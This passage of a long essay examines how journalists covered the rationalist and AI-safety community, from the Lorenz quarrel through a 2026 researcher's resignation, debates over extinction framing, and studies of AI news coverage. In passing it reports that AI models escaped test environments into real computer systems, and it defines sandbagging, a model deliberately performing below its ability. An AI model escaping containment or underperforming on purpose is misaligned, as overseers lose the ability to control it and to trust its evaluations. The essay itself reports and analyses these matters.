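The authors' side also still worried about hostile reporters. Taylor Lorenz, who runs the newsletter User Mag, had covered technology for the Times in 2020, when she and Balaji Srinivasan feuded in public. She has also worked for The Washington Post and The Atlantic, according to The Creative Independent's *Taylor Lorenz*. A publicist invited her to an event for the book in Los Angeles and confirmed her place. A few days later, by Lorenz's account, the publicist called to withdraw the invitation because Lorenz was too critical of Silicon Valley. Lorenz then described the book in her newsletter as widely panned and its authors as "anti-AI grifters".

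*I Hate Journalism's Culture Of Casual Calumny*, an essay in another newsletter, answered Lorenz. It quotes her at length and accepts that she had every right to publicise her treatment, which it calls very silly because the organisers were practically asking for bad coverage. But it objects that she took every available swipe at Yudkowsky, Soares and the people around them instead of simply telling the story. The essayist saw this as part of a wider habit of accusing people first and trying to understand them later, which rewards writers for proving that they are on the right side.

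That criticism is fair as applied to the word "grifter", which means someone who does not believe what he is selling. Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, and for most of that time it brought him modest pay and a lot of ridicule. He may be wrong, and he does ask for donations, but a swindler would have found a quicker way to make money, particularly after 2022, when AI companies were paying fortunes to people with much smaller followings. "Widely panned" was also an incomplete description of a bestseller that received some admiring reviews.

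The essay's broader charge about journalism is harder to assess from one angry newsletter. Lorenz had a real grievance, and the publicist's reason for turning her away was bizarre, given that the book asks governments to shut down Silicon Valley's most valuable industry. She told her readers that she did not cover the details of the AI industry much and had accepted the invitation with a casual "sure". If the publicist had let her in, she might have written something just as scathing, or nothing.

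## September to December 2026: a resignation turns the complaint around

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Within a week, news organisations in the United States, Israel, India and South Africa were covering him. In 2021 rationalists had complained that the Times judged Alexander by his associations. Many of the complaints in 2026 were the opposite, from writers who thought reporters were ignoring Coxon's associations and passing on the rationalists' message for them.

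### Seven posts and an answer from inside

Coxon's argument was more specific than most of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

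paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that goes through the seven posts closely, quotes two other passages that matter here. In one, Coxon suggested that the remedy "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the other, he accused executives of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. The fear itself was no secret, since the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023. But Coxon was telling reporters that they had been getting a toned-down version of it ever since.

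Coxon's colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to." Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Anthropic's press office told CBS that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which illustrated Coxon's point about phrasing.

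Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them on 13 September. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN. He agreed about the danger but not the remedy. In an essay published the day before, he had proposed "pacing" the technology, which he wrote did not mean halting the training of models. paddo thought Amodei had given up nothing by saying "I agree with Jacob".

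According to the Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar warning, drew about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

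Commentators disagree about why this one spread so much further. Lichtenberg (2026) raised the question in Fortune within two days, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, answered in the same magazine that the message was old and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. paddo credits the replies from inside the companies and cites Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who hold an opinion privately hear others voice it and then voice it themselves.

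The timing allows for this, because Stanciuc's article quoting Hubinger was already online in the middle of the night, California time. But that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Leike and Sharma had neither public support from senior colleagues nor a recent scare of this kind, so comparing the three resignations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

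### How "could" became a countdown

Coxon wrote that those who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." This is a report of a belief about a possibility. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay on science communication, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) asks reporters to keep the "could". Someone who predicts extinction by 2030 is claiming much more than someone who warns of it. They have to argue that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that the safeguards will fail, and that the result will be the death of everyone rather than a very bad cyberattack. Davila Montenegro still thinks the risk deserves investigation.

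Outlets differed in how certain they made Coxon's warning sound. The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026), a South African editorial, kept the "could". TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) kept it too, but the celebrity news site promised that Coxon would say "just how much time we have left", which implied that he knew. Its headline also mentioned robots, which Coxon had not done in the passages that other outlets quoted. *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* (2026), from Israel's i24NEWS, presented him as announcing that the scenario in which we all die "is coming soon".

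Sympathetic writers also made small mistakes in reporting Hubinger's views, each of which made his warning sound slightly worse. His estimate was for the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon meant the current decade, which has about four years left. Even paddo, who quotes Hubinger correctly in the body of the post, gives the figure in the summary as the chance of extinction "this decade". Stanciuc, who took care to be exact about Coxon, turned Hubinger's "not clearly on track" into a statement that Anthropic was not on a path to a plan.

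Other mistakes made Coxon seem more important than he was. i24NEWS called him both senior and a safety researcher, although he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Fortune ran AP's report under a headline about what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", but AP had correctly reported that the three years were at two companies. Reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, but if he joined in July, as the Daily Caller reported, he was there for ten weeks at most. Coxon added to the confusion by writing that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is literally true but misleads most readers, much as Metz's sentences about Charles Murray did.

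In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, an early criticism published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) faulted Coxon for not saying what people are supposed to do about it. This was partly unfair, because Coxon's sixth post did name a policy, the temporary ban. The post gave ordinary readers nothing to do, which is a fair complaint about a call to action but has little bearing on whether the warning is true.

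### The boy who read Bostrom

Journalists soon looked into Coxon's background. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that draws on a Wall Street Journal profile, opens by comparing him to Robert Oppenheimer. The comparison is absurd, since Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, while a former colleague told the Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher". Coxon is the son of a professor of medieval German literature, was good at mathematics from an early age, and read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford. According to the Journal, he later spent formative years among London's rationalists before moving to the United States.

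Coxon's background affects how much his testimony is worth, though perhaps less than his critics supposed. In his thread, he reports what people at OpenAI and Anthropic say in private and warns that the technology could kill everyone. His background is relevant to the private reports, because a reader needs to know whether he was in a position to hear such things and whether he might have heard what he expected to hear. But it stopped mattering much once Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who still worked at Anthropic, had confirmed the gist under their own names.

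Readers told that an insider has quit in alarm will naturally assume that something inside the company alarmed him. If he already feared superintelligence as a schoolboy, his fear is poor evidence about what the companies are doing, because he would probably have held it wherever he worked. His decision to leave is still some evidence, since he evidently thought the job acceptable when he took it. AP's first report could have given readers most of this context by adding that Coxon has worried about AI since he read a book about it at school. It left that out, and did not mention effective altruism or the rationalists. AP did report that sceptics regard such warnings as advertising, and that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt". He had not answered AP's request for comment.

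### A worldview that reporters leave out

The most ambitious advice to journalists came from Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and now attacks it. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of using technology to improve the human body or leave it behind. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters enormously in deciding what to do now.

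In *The Media Is Failing Us*, published on 2 November, Torres (2026) complained that major outlets kept giving a platform to members of this movement, and named Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Coxon and Soares. The essay lists seven questions that any journalist covering AI risk should be able to answer, ideally from memory, starting with what TESCREAL means. Torres argues that people in the movement want to build superintelligence so that they can create a new posthuman species and fill the universe with trillions of digital minds. According to Torres, the AI companies began as attempts to realise this vision, and profit came later. Torres objects that the companies warn that a "misaligned" superintelligence would kill everyone without adding that an "aligned" one would serve a plan in which human beings as we know them probably die out too.

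Part of this advice is excellent. Anyone who promises to align a machine with human values should expect reporters to ask whose values, and whether humans would still exist in the resulting future. Torres also has quotations as evidence. Musk has called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, a phrase close to the one he tweeted after reading Bostrom in 2014. Amodei has written that AI could let people radically alter their biology and even upload their minds, and by Torres's account he expects this within three to eight years. A reporter can ask both men about these statements without deciding whether either belongs to a movement.

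The acronym is harder to use. It is a critics' label, and a news report that applied it as neutral background would be taking Torres's side. By Torres's account it also covers both the people building superintelligence and people such as Soares, who wants governments to ban it, so a reader who learns that Coxon is a "TESCREAList" can't tell whether he wants the work to speed up or stop. The historical claim, that every major company in the race came directly out of the movement, fits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic much better than it fits Meta. The forecast that success would "almost certainly" end our species is at least as speculative as Coxon's. It holds only if the builders get what they want and ordinary people don't go on living alongside whatever they create.

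Torres also tells journalists that an existential risk is essentially anything that would prevent this posthuman utopia. Bostrom's 2002 definition gives this claim a basis, because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. But the definition lists annihilation first, and people can object to that without wanting to live in a computer.

Josh Marshall, the founder and editor of the liberal American political site Talking Points Memo, had a similar dislike but did not take it nearly as far. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published on 17 September, he admitted he lacked the knowledge to judge the dangers of AI. He had been "increasingly stuck" on how prominent rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists were in the AI world, and the Journal's profile of Coxon was only his latest example. He considers the popular versions of their ideas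 absurd, and it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people predicting disaster belonged to these groups. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using ERL as an abbreviation for the three groups.

When ten people all learned to fear AI from the same book, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that view independently, and a newspaper that quotes them one after another will make the alarm seem broader than it is. Hubinger's support for Coxon can be given less weight for the same reason, since he had worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. This concern applies much less to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent their careers on neural networks and came to the subject of AI risk late. A reporter would therefore help readers more by finding out who reached this conclusion independently than by counting how many people hold it.

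### Was it a campaign?

Ben Goertzel went further than Marshall and claimed that Coxon's resignation was part of an operation. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build the kind of general intelligence that Coxon fears, so his background is worth disclosing too. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he took the story at face value until his son started looking into it. He concluded that Coxon was a long-standing believer who had entered the industry and then timed his resignation with help from his network and its "well-honed media manipulation playbook".

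He offers four pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits' finances. For years, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has advised effective altruists to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon also told TIME that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do work "in that vein".

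All this supports the claim that Coxon held his views before he had the job, but it does not show that anyone directed him. Goertzel himself calls the scholarship figure "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is correct, a study grant four years earlier is a strange way to buy a resignation, particularly from a company in which the donor had invested early. The advice from 80,000 Hours is public, and Goertzel concedes that it isn't stupid, but Coxon hardly followed it. He did pretraining rather than safety work, left Anthropic within a few months and publicly attacked the company. Nor was he hiding an activist agenda, since he told TIME what he planned to do next.

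Other sceptics found better evidence of planning. The Journal's exclusive quoting Coxon came out 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes the timing of the exclusive as a sign of a press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees not to publish it before a set time. That is surely correct, and companies do the same when they launch products. The people running the three accounts may also have had advance notice, or they may have seen the thread quickly because people who work on AI policy spend a lot of time on X.

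Coxon wanted publicity and prepared for it. Yudkowsky had told effective altruists that the first rule was not to talk to reporters, but Coxon gave quotations or interviews to the Journal, CNN, Axios, WIRED, TIME and Fox News, most of them within days. A critic would need more than this to show that an organisation ran a campaign, such as messages, a shared draft or a payment connected with the resignation, and nobody has produced any of these. Amodei also went on CNN and agreed with Coxon, which a campaign could not easily have arranged.

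Coxon's own reply was about his motives. In *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Kanchwala reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that he gained nothing financially by going. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he did it for money, but it does not address Goertzel's criticism. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but objects that the public was introduced to him as a programmer with a sudden change of heart. The Journal's profile had corrected that impression within about ten days of the thread through ordinary reporting, by asking people who knew him.

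### Whose interests the story served

A larger group of critics thought the coverage helped the companies. Serazio argued that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). Tenbarge described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic (*I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, 2026). The science writer Philip Ball thought the industry had imposed the whole story on the public (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect).

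Ball's version has the history backwards. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger before the present AI companies existed, and Bostrom's book came out more than a year before OpenAI was founded. The industry took up an existing story that some of its founders believed, though they may also have found it useful. Goertzel thinks believers joined the industry to change it from inside, which is nearly the reverse of Ball's theory, so the two can't both be the main explanation of the same week's news.

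Anyone who calls the warnings a sales pitch also has to explain why a company would want such an advertisement when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. AI stocks fell in the days after the thread, as Lennard (2026) herself mentions in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Her argument in The Intercept is the strongest of this group because it does not depend on whether anyone is sincere. She writes that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" harms that people already know about. She is suspicious of the timing because the warnings arrived as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

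Coxon's thread explains the timing better. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown in the week after he posted it, when reporters covering AI were asking them about it. Lennard may still be right that such talk is convenient for them, but whether it draws readers' and voters' attention away from present harms is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), the veteran technology reporter Karl Bode criticised his own profession. He wrote that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone, on the word of a man who had worked only briefly at Anthropic. He mocked the Times for presenting Coxon to its listeners as part of a "rebellion" that would "change everything". He thought doom stories let news organisations collect clicks without confronting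 wealth and power, and predicted that nothing would come of this one.

"Change everything" does look foolish, and Bode is right that the thread offered almost no evidence for its forecast. But Coxon had written about systems that could improve themselves, hack anything and acquire real power, and a machine can do all of that without being conscious. Bode was attacking the version of the argument found in films like *The Terminator*, as critics of the rationalists had long done. Hamiel (2026), who writes about the risks of new technology, also rejected Coxon's claim, calling it preposterous in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, but for the opposite reason. Bode thought Coxon had spent too little time in the industry to know anything, while Hamiel thought Coxon had been absorbing the industry's ideas for too long.

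Bode also complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted. Coxon grew up in England and was still in London in 2021, so he could not have voted in the 2024 American election unless he was born an American citizen. On Fox News, he had praised Donald Trump as someone who might make "a good solid deal with China" and agreed with him that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. Bode called this climate change denialism, which exaggerates the quoted remarks. The appearance is better evidence of tactics than of political allegiance, because Coxon wants a treaty with China and has an obvious reason to flatter the president who would have to sign it.

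These critics tended to write about "the press" as though it had one opinion. Fortune alone published AP's fairly neutral report, Forlini's complaint and Serazio's essay on the sales pitch within about a month, and The Intercept and Prospect gave sceptics ample space. Readers who saw only the alarming headlines on 10 September would have missed this debate.

### Back in the Times

Some of the people Torres wanted reporters to treat with more suspicion were by now appearing regularly in the New York Times, the newspaper that had driven Alexander to delete his blog. On 1 October Bostrom appeared on *Interesting Times*, the podcast of the columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo the year before. On 26 October the Times's magazine ran a piece on laws for AI companies, which Torres cites as the latest example of the paper giving Kokotajlo a platform. With the episode on Coxon, that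 makes three appearances in about six weeks.

The access was real, but it came through the opinion pages and the magazine, not the technology desk, for which Metz had covered the rationalists. Douthat's job as an opinion host is to draw out a guest's ideas and argue with them, and he had read Slate Star Codex before the quarrel. The magazine has more room than a news page. Kokotajlo had also earned his hearing through his break with OpenAI and through "AI 2027", and the community's standing with reporters had little to do with it.

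Torres's complaint about such invitations is weaker because the hosts asked their guests what sort of future they were trying to save when they talked about extinction. Bostrom has been publishing his answer to that question for more than twenty years, and an hour with a columnist who is a practising Catholic is a fairly good opportunity to discuss it.

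## Did the distrust change coverage of AI risk?

No study isolates the effect of this distrust on news coverage. Measuring it would require something like a log of interview requests, recording who agreed, who refused and what the reporter then wrote, and nobody seems to have kept one. The evidence consists of content analyses, in which researchers tally what appears in large numbers of AI articles, and a few cases that the people involved have described in detail.

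The distrust could have affected coverage in several ways. When rationalists refused interviews, reporters may have relied on company spokespeople or on the rationalists' enemies. They may have described the community as an odd subculture and left out its argument because nobody would explain the argument to them. Reporters whom the community trusted may have got stories that others missed, and advocates who had given up on the press may have published their own material instead. Editors and readers may have learned to dismiss warnings they knew came from rationalists.

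### Who gets quoted

If refusals drove reporters to the companies, industry sources should be more common after 2020 than before, especially in articles about AI risk. The best early figures come from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

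Reporters therefore depended on industry before the Times took an interest in Slate Star Codex. Some effective altruists were already avoiding the press by 2018, but that can hardly explain this, because a reporter writing about a product such as a running shoe had no reason to call Eliezer Yudkowsky.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers the two years from November 2020, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. It uses one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven trained coders read the 1,588 articles that offered some interpretation of AI and recorded who offered it. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. People from business therefore supplied about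 36% of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, close to the British figure of a third.

Zai and colleagues also repeated the count with software, and politicians came first with 32.8%. The program could not reliably tell a politician who was speaking from one who was only the subject of a sentence. Most of the larger studies of AI news rely on software, so their figures should be read with similar care.

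*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. In these articles, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations.

The studies counted different things in different newspapers, so their figures of a third, 36% and 67% are weak evidence of a steep rise after the quarrel. The companies were also news in themselves by early 2024, when Musk sued OpenAI, which could account for some of any increase. A high share of industry voices does not mean that warnings were missing. Evan Hubinger works for Anthropic, so his statement that AI could kill everyone would count as an industry quotation by this method.

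Barakat also noticed that the Times tended to treat company insiders as the experts on what a technology could do, and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. It could have presented people in AI safety as sceptics too, even if they had answered every reporter's call.

Some evidence suggests that coverage depends on who speaks to the press. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen (2026) found that coverage in three leading American dailies was mostly cautious, but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. This supports the AI reporter who told LessWrong that silence from the safety community leaves publicists to shape the coverage. But a journalist who calls only the vendor may be writing a short product story, which would probably have been positive anyway.

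Refusals to be interviewed may well have affected some articles. Alexander never gave Metz an interview, and by his account the Times turned to people who hated him soon after he deleted his blog. But the article was mostly about his politics and his following, so it is weak evidence of how reporters covered AI.

Who appears in AI coverage probably depends more on fame than on willingness to talk to reporters. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that a very small number of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States got most of the group's mentions in the news. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, covers 12,000 articles from 2025. Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. Reporters would never have contacted most rationalists, so whether they were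 willing to talk made little difference to the totals.

### How often extinction comes up

Existential risk was a small part of AI news until at least late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) has the widest sample, with 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and sort the harms into categories that two of the researchers had tested by hand. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles reporting harm, or about 1,180 articles, which is just under 3% of the full sample. Among the articles reporting harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, and 32.9% covered legal harms, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

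These figures are rough. GPT-4o's overall score for matching the researchers' categories was only 0.60 out of 1, though it found at least 70% of the harms they had classed as existential. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, which probably removes much of the Times. It also ends before the publication of "AI 2027" and of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and before Coxon's resignation, so the share may well be higher now.

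Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the same news database and period to study six countries. They found 12,385 articles that reported harms, and GPT-4o matched their own coding much better, scoring 0.90. About 20% of the American articles mentioned failures or limits of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions. In that category, left-leaning outlets wrote about how easily chatbots' guardrails can be broken, while right-leaning ones focused on loss of control and the end of humanity.

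*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* shows a similar difference, with existential risks in 9.1% of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Liberal newspapers may have learned from the Times to associate the subject with the rationalists and avoid it. A simpler explanation is that the difference is not specific to existential risk, since right-leaning American outlets also reported several other dangers more often, including misuse of AI and bias, which they often presented as bias against conservatives. Comparable figures from before 2021 would help to decide between the two explanations, but neither study goes back that far.

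Much newspaper coverage of AI is about business and everyday use. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a set of notes on a 2026 study, reports that a commercial view of the technology dominated coverage worldwide, and that articles about AI made up only 0.9% of the Times's output. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. The three dailies studied by Vicsek and colleagues emphasized current uses and effects more than speculation about the future.

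Newspapers mostly report what has already happened, so one would expect only a small share of AI coverage to discuss human extinction even without the distrust. Distrust may have lowered that share a little further.

### Three profiles of one community

Reporters may have written about a subculture because they lacked access to the argument. That suspicion is harder to check by counting, since none of these content analyses has a category for descriptions of the community. If it were right, reporters with better access should have written less about people's habits and more about AI. Three long articles can be compared: Lewis-Kraus's in The New Yorker (July 2020), Metz's in the Times (February 2021), and Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, also in The New Yorker (2024).

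Lewis-Kraus wrote about the quarrel with the press, so AI risk was in the background. The blog was offline at the time, and he opened with the short farewell post that had replaced it. He also drew on Alexander's earlier writing and tweets by investors who supported Alexander. Aaronson noted that Lewis-Kraus quoted Alexander at enough length to show his style, which the Times never did.

Metz had a good deal of access, though not to Alexander. Aaronson, Friedman and Piper all talked to him. In his New York Times article *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), he also quoted an outsider, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studied social networks at a Swiss university and worried that the blog was letting extremist views trickle into the technology world. Metz mentioned the fear of AI but did not explain it, although Aaronson had spent hours on the phone with him and would gladly have explained it.

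Marantz had the most access of the three, and AI risk was his subject. Katja Grace, who talks to almost any journalist who asks, let him into her home. The opening of his article, part of which appears in *OK DOOMER*, describes her flat in an old machinist's factory in Berkeley, with air purifiers in the corners and a stock of non-perishable food. It also quotes her describing her job as "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world."

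Marantz's account of a technical conversation is typical of the genre in mixing accurate explanation with colorful detail. In Grace's kitchen, two computer scientists, both called Daniel, are debating "capabilities elicitation" (whether anyone can be sure they have seen everything a model can do) and "sandbagging" (whether a model can deliberately perform below its ability). Marantz defines both terms briefly and accurately. He also describes a man called Todd, who unfolds a lawn chair in the middle of the living room, closes his eyes for a while, then folds up the chair and leaves without a word.

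The reporter with the best access included plenty of the subculture. Harper's had done the same in 2015, after Frank sat through an entire workshop. A magazine writer who gets into someone's house will describe it, largely because editors send writers there to do that. Better access seems to have led to more coverage of both the argument about AI risk and the subculture.

Members of the community liked both New Yorker articles much better than the Times one. ZMD told Metz that he and others he had talked to found them far fairer. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised at how honest and balanced Marantz had been. Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, objected that it was more about the people than their ideas. Grace disagrees with such complaints. She wrote on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that people who would prefer a New Yorker article about a technical paper, without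 the personal anecdotes, misunderstand what makes such an article valuable.

Outsiders could see the Times article differently. *Go read this slate star codex silicon valley nytimes blog*, a recommendation from the technology site The Verge, called it "a compelling look" at the thinking of many people in the industry. When rationalists call an article fair, their judgment partly reflects how they felt about being its subject.

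These three articles are too few to establish what caused the differences between them. The New Yorker gives its writers more room and a looser style than a newspaper does, and Metz wrote after a campaign against his own paper. Marantz wrote after ChatGPT, when editors wanted to explain AI risk and readers already had some idea what it was. The three writers also had different temperaments and subjects. Any of these differences could be the explanation, and access might have had no effect. The articles are also among the best known about the community, so they may be unlike the hundreds of shorter ones that most people read.

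### Scoops and self-publishing

Trust did help Kelsey Piper, a member of the community, get an important story. She obtained the documents that forced OpenAI to release its former employees from their promise of silence. But she also understood the company well enough to know why the contracts mattered, and a former employee might have chosen her for that competence alone. If trust were essential, reporters the community liked should have gotten most of the big stories about AI risk.

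Distrust of the press did not keep Geoffrey Hinton or Coxon from going to large newspapers. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, he gave probably the most important interview about AI risk that year to Cade Metz of The New York Times, the reporter rationalists warned one another about. Hinton later complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left in order to criticise Google. Coxon, who had moved in rationalist circles in London, gave his exclusive to The Wall Street Journal. Sources who want to reach the whole country have good reasons to choose a large newspaper, even if their friends distrust its reporters.

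The distrust probably didn't cause advocates to publish for themselves, either. Yudkowsky had been writing directly for his readers since 2006, well before the quarrel with the Times, and AI companies publish their own views in essays and blog posts without any such quarrel. By 2023, people in AI safety circles also had a more urgent motive, which was to reach governments in time.

Distrust may have made advocates more eager to control their wording, but they still depended on reporters to cover what they published. The Times covered "AI 2027" on the day it came out, and its authors welcomed the coverage. Controlling the wording helped them with the one-sentence extinction statement, but much less with Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which critics remember for the word "airstrike".

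### Judging a warning by where it came from

Some journalists and critics did hold the argument's origins against it. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, gives two examples from 2023. The Washington Post described the danger as hypothetical and traced it to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". It also quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Nature's editors also wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, but their reason was that AI was already doing harm. That objection would apply equally to a warning from a Nobel laureate with no connection to the rationalists, whereas the Post's would not.

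If affiliation matters, the press should take the same warning more seriously when it comes from outside the community. Yudkowsky's prediction drew laughter at the White House in March 2023, but two months later news organisations treated the extinction statement, which Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed, as serious news. By then, senior politicians were also taking the subject seriously.

That contrast may reflect distrust, but it has other possible explanations. Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists and Yudkowsky has no degree, so even a reporter who had never heard of the rationalists could reasonably weigh their opinions differently. The messages also differed, since the statement contained no forecast or proposal for airstrikes.

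Even if readers do discount what rationalists say, bad relations with reporters may not be the reason. The collapse of FTX and the investigations by TIME and Bloomberg had damaged the reputation of both movements by the spring of 2023. Critics such as Torres object to the movement's idea of a good future, and would do so even if it had good relations with the press. The 2026 articles about Coxon's background show that writers thought his associations mattered, but they don't show how many readers changed their minds.

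An experiment could answer this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show people the same warning and vary only the description of the speaker, for example as a professor, a company employee or a member of the rationalist community. Differences in how far people believed the warning would show how much they discount it because of who gives it. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk, although two political scientists have used a similar method to settle a related argument.

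### What extinction headlines do to readers

Some critics would prefer less coverage of extinction because they believe it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

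In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

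Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Immediate harms remained the larger worry, and in the third experiment people in every group thought them more likely than existential ones.

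One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, where the limit is 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. The title is therefore a little too confident, but the lack of a consistent effect is still a good reason to doubt that a few headlines distract people much from immediate harms.

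The experiments measured audiences, not newsrooms, legislators or research funders. Attention really is limited in newsrooms, because a reporter who spends the week on superintelligence cannot spend it on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Reading five headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than following the news in September 2026.

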